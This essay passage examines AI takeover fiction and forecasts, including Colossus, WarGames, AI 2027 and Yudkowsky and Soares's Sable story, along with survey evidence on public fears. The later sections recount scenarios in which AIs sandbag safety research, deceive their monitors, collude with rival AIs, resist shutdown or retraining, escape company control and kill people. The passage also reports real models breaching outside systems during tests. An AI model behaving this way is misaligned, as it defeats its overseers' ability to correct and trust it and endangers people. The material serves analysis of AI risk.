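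The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. Adding a cause made the outcome seem more than three times as likely, although adding detail to an event can never make it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman published these results in 1983, along with similar ones. University students estimated a 2.2 per cent chance of a flood that drowned more than a thousand people, but a 3.1 per cent chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

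Motives have a similar effect. In another test, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. They ranked "killed one of his employees" higher when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Novelists supply causes and motives all the time because readers complain when a plot lacks them. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky suggests that futurists' detailed predictions may convince people in the same way.

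The forecasters have a partial defence. No one in Istanbul saw both versions, so nobody gave contradictory answers. The people who read about Poland had learned of a route to a crisis that the others may not have considered, and they could reasonably have given a higher figure because of it. In that case the other group's estimate was too low, and the extra detail corrected an oversight. The experiment shows that the two averages cannot both be right, but not which was closer to the truth. The fact that the superpowers kept up relations in 1983 does little to settle this, since both groups had thought a break extremely unlikely.

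### Seven steps to *Colossus*

The plot of *Colossus* needs at least seven things to happen:

1. One superpower gives a computer sole command of its nuclear weapons.
2. Its rival does the same.
3. The computers turn out to be more capable than their designers intended.
4. The governments let them communicate freely.
5. The computers decide to cooperate.
6. The governments give in when the computers fire missiles.
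7. Nobody manages to disarm the computers afterwards.

If each of a plot's seven steps has a 70 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has a chance of 0.7⁷, or about 8 per cent. At 50 per cent per step, the chance is less than 1 per cent. A reader can therefore find every step more likely than not and still have good reason to think the whole plot unlikely.

Giving every step the same probability hides which steps are most doubtful. Most readers will find it hardest to believe that a government would give up control of its missiles. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the chance that its rival would do the same is 50 per cent, and the other five steps have a 90 per cent chance each, the whole plot has a chance of about 1.5 per cent. Nearly all the doubt is about the first two steps, so evidence about how governments treat their nuclear weapons would be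 far more useful than evidence about whether computers can cooperate.

This kind of calculation can also mislead in the other direction, because anyone can make a future look impossible by dividing it into enough steps. The First World War happened, even though a historian could find a hundred uncertain steps leading to it. People may also underestimate how likely the later steps are because they judge them by today's world. Giving in to a computer's demands sounds unlikely now, but a government that had already given it control of its missiles would have few alternatives.

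A takeover may still be likely even if the plot of *Colossus* is improbable, because many different plots can have the same outcome. P-1 commands no missiles at first, the humanoids offer free trials, and Asimov's Machines falsify an engineer's figures. If there were ten such routes to a takeover, each independent of the others and with an 8 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent.

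The ten routes are unlikely to be independent, however, because many of them need the same thing to happen first. Suppose all ten require somebody to build a machine that can outmanoeuvre whole governments, and the chance of that is 20 per cent. Each route can still have an 8 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one of them happens cannot exceed 20 per cent, however many more such routes a novelist invents. Both sceptics and people who worry about a takeover would therefore do better to argue about a shared requirement like this one than about any single plot.

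### Would people stop at one of the steps?

Some critics of AI risk argue that each step towards a takeover gives people a chance to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose answer to a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

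Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will have important choices to make, but they doubt that people will still have them once somebody has built a superintelligence. Such a machine would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might get the resources it needed without their consent. I. J. Good made a similar point in 1970 about switching a machine off, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed.

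Good's passage is a very short story that works as an argument. He only needs to show that being ready to switch a machine off might not be enough, and one believable case does that without predicting that events will go this way or estimating how likely they are. *Colossus* is a useful reply to Schmidt's question for the same reason. The leaders in the novel notice almost everything and still give way, because each refusal would harm them more than the next concession.

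A story can only serve as evidence if readers have some independent reason to accept its steps. *The Terminator* shows a robot sent back in time, but that doesn't make time travel possible. Readers can compare the leaders' concessions in *Colossus* with how real governments behave under threat, but they have no real case to compare with AM's hatred in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream".

### Stories as a source of possibilities

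Good thought it sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously, but he did not say that it made his intelligence explosion more likely. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, also defends fiction without treating it as a forecast. He expects the imagination that goes into novels and films to be extremely important for understanding the range of possible futures. Despite their results, Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, though they objected to using them as the main way to estimate a probability.

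Scenario planners try to keep these uses separate. They write several incompatible accounts of the future and ask whether a plan would work in all of them. Planners at the oil company Shell used this method in the early 1970s to prepare managers for a sharp rise in oil prices, before the crisis of 1973. The takeover stories can serve the same purpose if people read them together. A government that had read only *Colossus* might think it could prevent a takeover by requiring a person's consent for every missile launch. That rule would have saved both governments in the story, but it would not have helped against Williamson's humanoids, who need no missiles.

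Ed Finn, who founded a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, once used *The Terminator* mainly as shorthand, to give audiences a common starting point for serious discussion. He writes in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that he came to see writers and researchers as exploring the same nearby possibilities and learning from each other. Yudkowsky's objection applies more to the shorthand than to this later view, because an audience that starts from a film also starts from the film's questions.

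According to MIT Media Lab's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, some AI experts now hope that new stories in which things go well can help people imagine better futures than the *Terminator* films do. Such stories might suggest goals worth pursuing, but they are no better as evidence than stories written to frighten people.

Evidence that a plot could come true has to come from outside the story, and researchers have found a little for some plots. Williamson's humanoids, for example, have modest real counterparts. Scott and Yampolskiy collect cases of perverse instantiation from programs that improve by variation and selection. In one case, students had to write programs that played a game like noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One program learned to request moves so far away that its opponents' programs crashed, and it won by default. In another, a researcher bred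 simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, expecting them to walk or run. They evolved to be tall and stiff instead, and gained speed by falling over.

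## Have these stories changed what the public and governments believe?

A story can change people's minds even if it is poor evidence. Commentators often say that films such as *The Terminator* have taught the public to fear AI. This combines three separate claims: that people know the stories, that their fears resemble the plots, and that the stories caused those fears, so that people who had never come across the stories would worry less. Surveys support the first claim well and the second to some extent. Most of the few studies that test the third have found small effects or none.

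### How well people know the stories

Many British newspapers and websites illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator, according to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018). In Japan, the usual picture of an intelligent machine is Doraemon, a blue robot cat. The report resulted from four workshops in Cambridge and London in 2017 and 2018, attended by more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and artists. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that a Terminator appeared in every early article about the institute's work.

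The workshops collected expert opinion and did not measure what the public knew. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None studied science or technology. Fifty brought up science fiction without being asked. About a third used a film's title instead of a description. One, for example, answered a question about a bad future with "Like the Matrix!" Another student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it unprompted.

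The interviewers had asked the students to imagine a very negative future with robots, which probably encouraged such answers. Six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, two called it highly realistic, and most thought it greatly exaggerated a real problem. They typically expected its worst scenarios in 100 to 200 years, if at all.

### How far people's fears resemble the plots

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works about AI and sorted their themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing each other. They hope for powerful weapons but fear that the machines will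 turn on them. In Cave and Dihal's account, each hope turns into its matching fear when people lose control of the machines. The 300 works include non-fiction, so the categories do not show that novelists had these ideas first.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), then put the four hopes and four fears to an online sample of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI answered questions about each idea. These are the results for the four fears and for the hope of military strength:

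| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Enhance human bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

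Many people had a fear that resembles the takeover stories, but more people worried about becoming unnecessary. Concern did not depend much on having heard an idea before. Only 20 per cent had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, yet 51 per cent found the idea concerning.

The survey's wording may make the answers seem closer to takeover stories than they are. A computer can be "more powerful than us" without controlling anybody, so the 30 per cent who thought this likely may not all have expected an AI takeover. Respondents also reported only whether they had come across each idea "in the media or in conversation", which includes news reports as well as films.

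When respondents explained AI in their own words, a quarter of those who answered mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, most often Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and only two named *The Terminator*. Among poorer and less educated respondents, 39 per cent were familiar with the idea of powerful computers, against 47 per cent of the better-off. This surprised Cave and colleagues because tabloid newspapers so often use Terminator pictures. They recommended further research into where people get these ideas.

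### Did the films cause the fears?

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on them, has asked whether anyone would fear them if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, 2018). Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public.

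The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2018 study, which they summarise in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which reminded them of killer robots before they gave an opinion. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots".

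Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. People who had seen many science fiction films opposed the weapons more than others did, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter had found in earlier polling that the campaign's name did not affect support for a ban, and concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had.

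Young and Carpenter decided who answered the film questions first, so the extra opposition among reminded fans is evidence that the reminder affected them, though an effect found in only one small group is more likely to be a fluke. The film-watching results don't by themselves show that films changed anyone's views, because people who choose to watch dozens of them may differ from others in ways that also affect their view of weapons. The experiment would also miss any influence that everyone in the sample had already absorbed, since a reminder lasting a few minutes cannot undo a lifetime of hearing about robots.

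Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). About 19 per cent ticked "take over the world" on a list of things AI can do, while 51 per cent ticked "replace human jobs". People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to believe in a takeover than people who did not.

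Respondents who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically were slightly more likely to expect an AI takeover, at 24 per cent against 19 per cent of those who thought it unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report this relationship as statistically significant, but chance alone would produce a gap that large between those two groups almost one time in five. Their test may also have counted undecided respondents. Even if the relationship is real, the causation could run the other way, since people who already expect a takeover will find films about it more realistic. Respondents who found the portrayals realistic were also much more optimistic about AI's future.

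Other studies suggest that the effect of fiction depends on what else people see. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the same Americans more than once. Following technology news predicted a change in support for AI, while the role of science fiction viewing depended on other habits, such as following that news. Brewer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that used pictures of either menacing machines, such as Skynet, or helpful robots. Support for AI was lowest when menacing pictures accompanied a text about AI out of control, and highest when helpful robots accompanied a text about progress. Images from films can therefore shift opinion, at least briefly.

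Later research has not overturned these results. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, concludes that fiction gives people a frame of reference for AI but affects their views in complex ways that depend on context. The students in Budapest relied less on films after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, because they now had experience of their own. It made the films look silly to some students, while others wondered what might come next if a program could already talk so well.

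According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. *The Terminator* had already been famous for decades by 2021, so it cannot explain the increase by itself. It may still affect which dangers people think of when news about AI worries them.

### *WarGames* and Reagan's question

A film can also affect policy by influencing a single viewer, the president. John Badham's *WarGames* (1983) begins with a surprise drill in which many American missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. Engineers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, replace the officers with a computer called WOPR, which constantly simulates possible wars and learns from them. David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, has his home computer dial every number in a Californian town to find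 a games company. He reaches WOPR instead, guesses a password its designer left behind, and starts a game of Global Thermonuclear War, playing as the Soviet Union.

WOPR shows the Soviet attack on NORAD's screens, and the officers believe it. The computer continues after David hangs up, because it is trying to win and cannot tell the game from a real war. When the generals are about to retaliate, David and the designer persuade them to wait until they know whether any bombs have landed, and staff at the bases report no damage. WOPR then tries to work out the launch codes and fire the missiles itself. Nobody dares disconnect it, because that would launch all the missiles. David and the designer make it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games cannot be won. It runs through every nuclear war it can devise, finds no winner in any of them, and stops.

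Lawrence Lasker, one of the writers of *WarGames*, was a family friend of President Ronald Reagan, who watched the film at Camp David the weekend it opened. A few days later, Reagan described the plot to a meeting of advisers and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". The fullest account of these events is by the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a 2016 article for *The New York Times* and his book *Dark Territory*.

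In September 1984, fifteen months after the film's release, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). It set a policy for protecting the government's computers and communications from intruders and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in carrying it out.

Experts had been working on the problem long before Reagan saw *WarGames* in 1983. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had been giving roughly the same warning as the film since 1967, when he said that intruders might get into military computers that people shared remotely. He led a study for the Defense Department that reported in 1970, and the department set up a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. Ware also advised the film's writers. When they wondered whether anyone could reach a NORAD computer by telephone, he told them that even a secure system might have an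 open line so that staff could work from home at weekends.

The film clearly prompted Reagan's question and probably led to the directive being issued sooner, but the experts had already identified the weakness and begun work on it. NSDD-145 also deals with human intruders like David rather than machines like WOPR. It does not address whether a computer should control nuclear missiles, so it is poor evidence that stories of machine takeover changed nuclear policy.

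Some scholars also credit *WarGames* with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. A House committee had described the film's automatic dialling as realistic when it recommended an earlier computer crime law in 1984. But Congress also had real cases to consider. In 1983, young hackers known as the 414s broke into a computer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists design nuclear weapons, and reporters called the break-in "the *WarGames* case".

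### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at Camp David before he signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The film's villain is the Entity, an AI that has escaped human control. It tricks the crew of a Russian submarine into firing a torpedo, which turns round and sinks them. Governments then compete for a key that could let one of them control the Entity, so the plot combines a machine takeover with rivalry between the great powers.

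The claim that the film influenced Biden comes from Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been worried about what could go wrong with AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. This is a modest claim, and Reed also said Biden had seen what real AI could do, such as making fake images of him and copying a voice from three seconds of speech.

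Biden's staff were working on AI policy well before the film opened on 12 July 2023. They published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and the heads of leading AI companies came to the White House in May 2023. On 21 July, the White House announced that it was preparing an executive order. The order covered fraud, discrimination and jobs, and it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Reed did not connect any of this with the film. Reagan's viewing led to a question, a review and an answer, whereas the Biden story shows only that a president already acting on AI saw a film about it. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

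References to fiction in official documents are even weaker evidence. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal finds it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report mentions Asimov's Laws of Robotics, but officials can discuss the Laws without adopting them.

### Do takeover stories distract people from present harms?

Many critics think takeover stories do damage even if few people believe them literally. They argue that the public and legislators can attend to only so many dangers, and that a robot uprising makes a better story than a program that unfairly refuses loans. As a result, governments may focus on a remote danger while AI harms people now. The Royal Society warned of this in 2018 and gave bias, privacy and unreliable digital infrastructure as examples of problems that are hard to dramatise. Spiegel (2024) likewise argues in *Criticizing Ethics According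 to Artificial Intelligence* that people overestimate the danger of an armed AI with its own goals and underestimate deepfakes and the loss of privacy.

This argument is stronger the further off a takeover is. The Royal Society's report described human-like AI as possibly decades or centuries away, if anyone could build it at all. AI has since advanced much faster than the report suggested, so governments can no longer put the question off just because a takeover seems far off.

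A related argument is that talk of all-powerful machines helps the companies that build AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. It uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date. Nobody can check such promises now, so they can attract money and attention for years. Warnings of catastrophe can help too, because they let investors say they are protecting humanity's future. Those investors can then present a risky bet as a moral duty and themselves as better guardians than elected governments.

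Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes these visions from novels and films. They appear in company scenarios, prototypes and technical documents, and people take them more seriously because they come from engineers. The argument can therefore hold even if *Colossus* and *The Terminator* had no influence.

The AI industry does not always benefit from takeover stories, however. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments stop or strictly limit its development. Such restrictions would cost AI companies a great deal. The investor Marc Andreessen wants faster development and dismisses people who urge caution by associating them with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses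 on present harms to marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse a technology.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each of these outlooks makes some policies hard to imagine. They say people who fear extinction favour central control, enthusiasts reject regulation, and some critics of present harms come to see reform as futile. This is plausible, but three manifestos can only show what their writers want, not whether the manifestos influenced any government.

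The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the much greater concern throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that one worry simply pushes out the other. The experiments did not measure how newspapers divide their space or how legislators divide their time, and either could still be lopsided.

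Even if critics could prove that films caused most people's fear of AI, that would not show the fear to be mistaken. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Reagan's worry about military computers came from a film, and when Vessey looked into it, he found that the weakness was real. Similarly, a company's financial interest in a warning is a good reason to check it, but does not make it false.

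The origin of a belief matters when a person has no other reason for holding it. Someone who expects an AI takeover only because of Skynet is treating a story as evidence and should be less confident. But people may also dismiss a real concern because it sounds like science fiction, as Vicsek and Pinter point out.

People who have thought at length about whether AI threatens human survival mostly disagree about things that evidence could help to settle. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about this question. Optimists and pessimists seldom disagreed about present facts. They differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human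 extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones.

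## Do today's scenarios of a US–China race repeat the Cold War plots?

The best-known recent forecast of an AI takeover has much the same plot as *Colossus*, with China in place of the Soviet Union. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how two rival powers build AI systems that make a deal with each other and leave both countries powerless. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group. He and his co-authors wrote two endings, a more hopeful one in which the leading company slows down in time and a race ending, which they thought more likely.

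### The race ending

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its AI models to speed up research on better ones. China puts its best researchers and much of its computing power behind a single company, DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it. The US President orders cyberattacks in response, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

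By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Its goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown. It does most of its work well but holds back on the safety research that might expose it. Instead of trying to escape, it plans to build a successor that shares its goals.

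Agent-3, an older model that monitors Agent-4, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety tasks when random noise disturbs them, as if the noise had interrupted an effort to do the tasks badly. Somebody leaks the researchers' warning to *The New York Times*. A committee of company executives and government officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

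Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which soon advises most senior officials and is better at office politics than any of them. China's leader offers large concessions for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the US should stop when it is winning. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could still have regained control, though hardly anyone notices.

The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Despite their different goals, the two secretly agree to help each other against the humans. Agent-5 tells American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and DeepCent-2 makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments respond by letting their AI systems run huge zones of robot factories. Unlike the robots in Philip K. Dick's "The Defenders", which fake a war to keep the peace, these systems encourage a real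 arms race because it gets them factories and armies.

In 2029, the two AI systems propose a treaty to replace themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 is supposed to want America and China to flourish, but it pursues a compromise between the two systems' own goals. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

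### A bargain between machines that do not trust each other

In *Colossus*, Jones never explained why his two computers trust each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues propose a mechanism in which each country replaces its AI chips with new ones that run only the agreed successor, while the other country watches. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own machines that already run the new system, as well as everything its rival has. Hiding a few data centres of old chips is also risky, because the new system will look for them.

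This deters cheating better late in the process than early, because a country that has replaced only 2 per cent of its chips has little to fear from the new ones. Both AI systems must also be sure from the start that the successor has the goals they agreed on, which requires them to understand its mind in detail. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* treats this as easy for any superintelligence that has learned to set another AI's goals. The humans in the story have not learned to do this, so they can inspect the chips but cannot check the successor's goals.

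People in Jones's novel *Colossus* give in because the computers fire missiles, whereas governments in *AI 2027* hand over power because the machines are useful and a rival might use them more. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, that if one country does not put its AI systems in charge of a rapid industrial build-up, another will, and will then defeat it. Lem in 1959 and Cade in 1966 made this argument about strategy machines. The later version adds a reason for the machines to want the rivalry to continue for a while.

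### How they wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the plot to trends, war games, expert advice and experience at OpenAI. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. They also published research supplements on computing power, security, AI goals, when the main milestones would come, and how fast progress would be after them. Novels may still have influenced them, but war games offer a simpler explanation for the resemblance, because anyone who imagines two hostile powers with very capable machines has to ask what the machines would do about each other.

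Some supplements shaped the story more than others. According to Lifland, the estimates of computing power and the most likely guess about the AI systems' goals came early and were used directly in the story. The forecasts of dates came later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. They affected the spacing of some milestones but mainly explained reasoning that was already in the story. The date in the title is therefore based more on Kokotajlo's judgement in early 2024 than readers might assume from the charts beside the text.

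Lifland said they chose a story because few people who talked about AI takeover had worked out what one would look like, and because a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. This vividness carries the risk that Tversky and Kahneman found in detailed forecasts. Lifland accepts that the details are improbable. He recalled giving the AI goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, because any specific guess about them will probably be wrong.

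A forecaster cannot solve this problem by choosing the most likely event at every point. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A story that always follows the likelier path would never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in the five years *AI 2027* covers is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84 per cent. A realistic future therefore needs some unlikely events, although nobody can know which ones. Lifland thinks that he and his colleagues probably included too few.

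Kokotajlo has used this method before with some success. In a less detailed scenario from August 2021, he predicted that models would reason step by step in text, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that companies would spend $100 million on training a single model. This record is a better reason to take *AI 2027* seriously than the scenario's polish, but it is only one forecast by one author, and he did not have to predict the behaviour of machines cleverer than he is.

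In *AI 2027*, officials underestimate AI in May 2027 partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that many things that sounded like science fiction have become real in the past decade, but that people's sense of what is reasonable to discuss expands just fast enough to stay ahead of these developments. This is a fair answer to someone who rejects a forecast because it sounds like science fiction. But many other things that sounded like science fiction never happened, so the resemblance does not support the forecast either.

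### The dates since then

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that some of these reports compared two different kinds of estimate. The year 2027 had been the mode, the single most likely year. A median is the date by which an event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened, and it can be much later than the mode if the forecast has a long tail of later dates.

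Between April 2025 and January 2026, however, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual work went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. They then moved some of their estimates earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

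Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated in August that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in the story. They judged that the story's title for early 2026, "Coding Automation", had turned out well, but that its title for the middle of the year, "China Wakes Up", had not. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and puts most new chips into one enormous site. The forecasters think they would have heard if this had happened. They still consider 12 per cent a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. One index put the best Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones, but the forecasters suspect the real gap is larger.

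So the technical part of the forecast has been more accurate than the geopolitical part. This matters for the comparison with the Cold War because the vote to keep using Agent-4 depends on a rival being close behind and fully committed to the race.

### A takeover without a second superpower

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned in 2007 against treating fiction as evidence, has also published a takeover story. It is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

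In their story, a company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, working on hard mathematical problems overnight. Sable reasons partly in a form that people cannot read. It realises that further training may change what it wants, and finds a way to prevent this. After Galvanic releases it to customers, Sable copies itself outside the company's control, obtains money, and recruits or deceives people who can act for it. It later arranges the release of a virus that causes cancer. The survivors need AI to design their treatments and robots to replace lost workers, so they build more of both. Sable eventually becomes far more intelligent and takes the planet's resources for its own purposes.

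Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow this path. They say the end is easier to predict than the route, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing the winning moves. That is a reasonable use of a story, but their main claim depends on the machine being that much stronger and wanting something incompatible with human survival, and they leave the case for both to the rest of the book.

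Sable resembles P-1, the program in Ryan's 1977 novel that spreads through the telephone network, whereas Agent-4 stays inside the company that built it. Lifland argues that an AI has reason to stay because the leading companies own most of the advanced chips. An escaped AI would have little computing power, and the AI systems inside the companies would soon outpace it. An AI that stays and appears trustworthy may gain control of the company and then influence over the government. He thinks escape makes more sense for an AI that cannot pass its goals to its successor, because it will lose its chance if it waits.

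The two stories suggest different remedies. A credible treaty between the United States and China would remove the main argument for continuing to use Agent-4, but it would not stop Galvanic unless it also limited what a single company could train. The killing is also a less certain part of the forecast than either ending suggests. Lifland thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

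### *Colossus*, *AI 2027* and late 2026

| | *Colossus* (1966) | *AI 2027*, race ending | The world in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the systems | Two governments, with one machine each | A leading American company, increasingly tied to the government, and a Chinese national project | Several American companies and several Chinese ones |
| How secret the work is | Each government hides its machine until it is finished | OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, but Chinese spies know about them | Companies sell many of their models and publish test results, but keep some stronger ones back |
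| Whether machines command nuclear weapons | Yes, with no human veto | The story never says so, but the armed forces take people out of other military decisions | No known case; the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should keep control |
| How rival systems deal with each other | They merge and force both governments to accept it | They make a secret bargain, then design a successor | No known bargain between the two countries' systems |
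| Who can stop | Nobody, once the machines start | The committee and the President, until about the end of 2027 | Companies and governments, though none can make its foreign rivals stop |

The sharpest difference from the novel *Colossus* concerns nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The statement is not a treaty, provides for no inspections and does not bind Russia. Still, it shows that both governments reject the first and least believable step in the novel's plot, handing control of nuclear weapons to a machine. It offers much less protection against the plot of *AI 2027*, where the machines gain power through advice, factories and conventional weapons.

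The contest is also less even than the one between Colossus and Guardian. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. The larger one, in Tennessee, is called Colossus 2, though the name may not come from the novel, since a codebreaking machine at Bletchley Park was also called Colossus. Two sites are too few to compare national totals, but the estimate is consistent with the view that China is close behind in the quality of its models and far behind in its ability to run them.

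Inside the United States, by contrast, the race is closer than Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined. They put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, while AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes two American rivals only one month behind the leader. The leading company might fear these rivals more than China, and a US–China agreement would then remove only part of the pressure to hurry.

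People can still stop today's systems, but containing them is harder than it should be. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted the evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned and found no attempt by the models to hide it.

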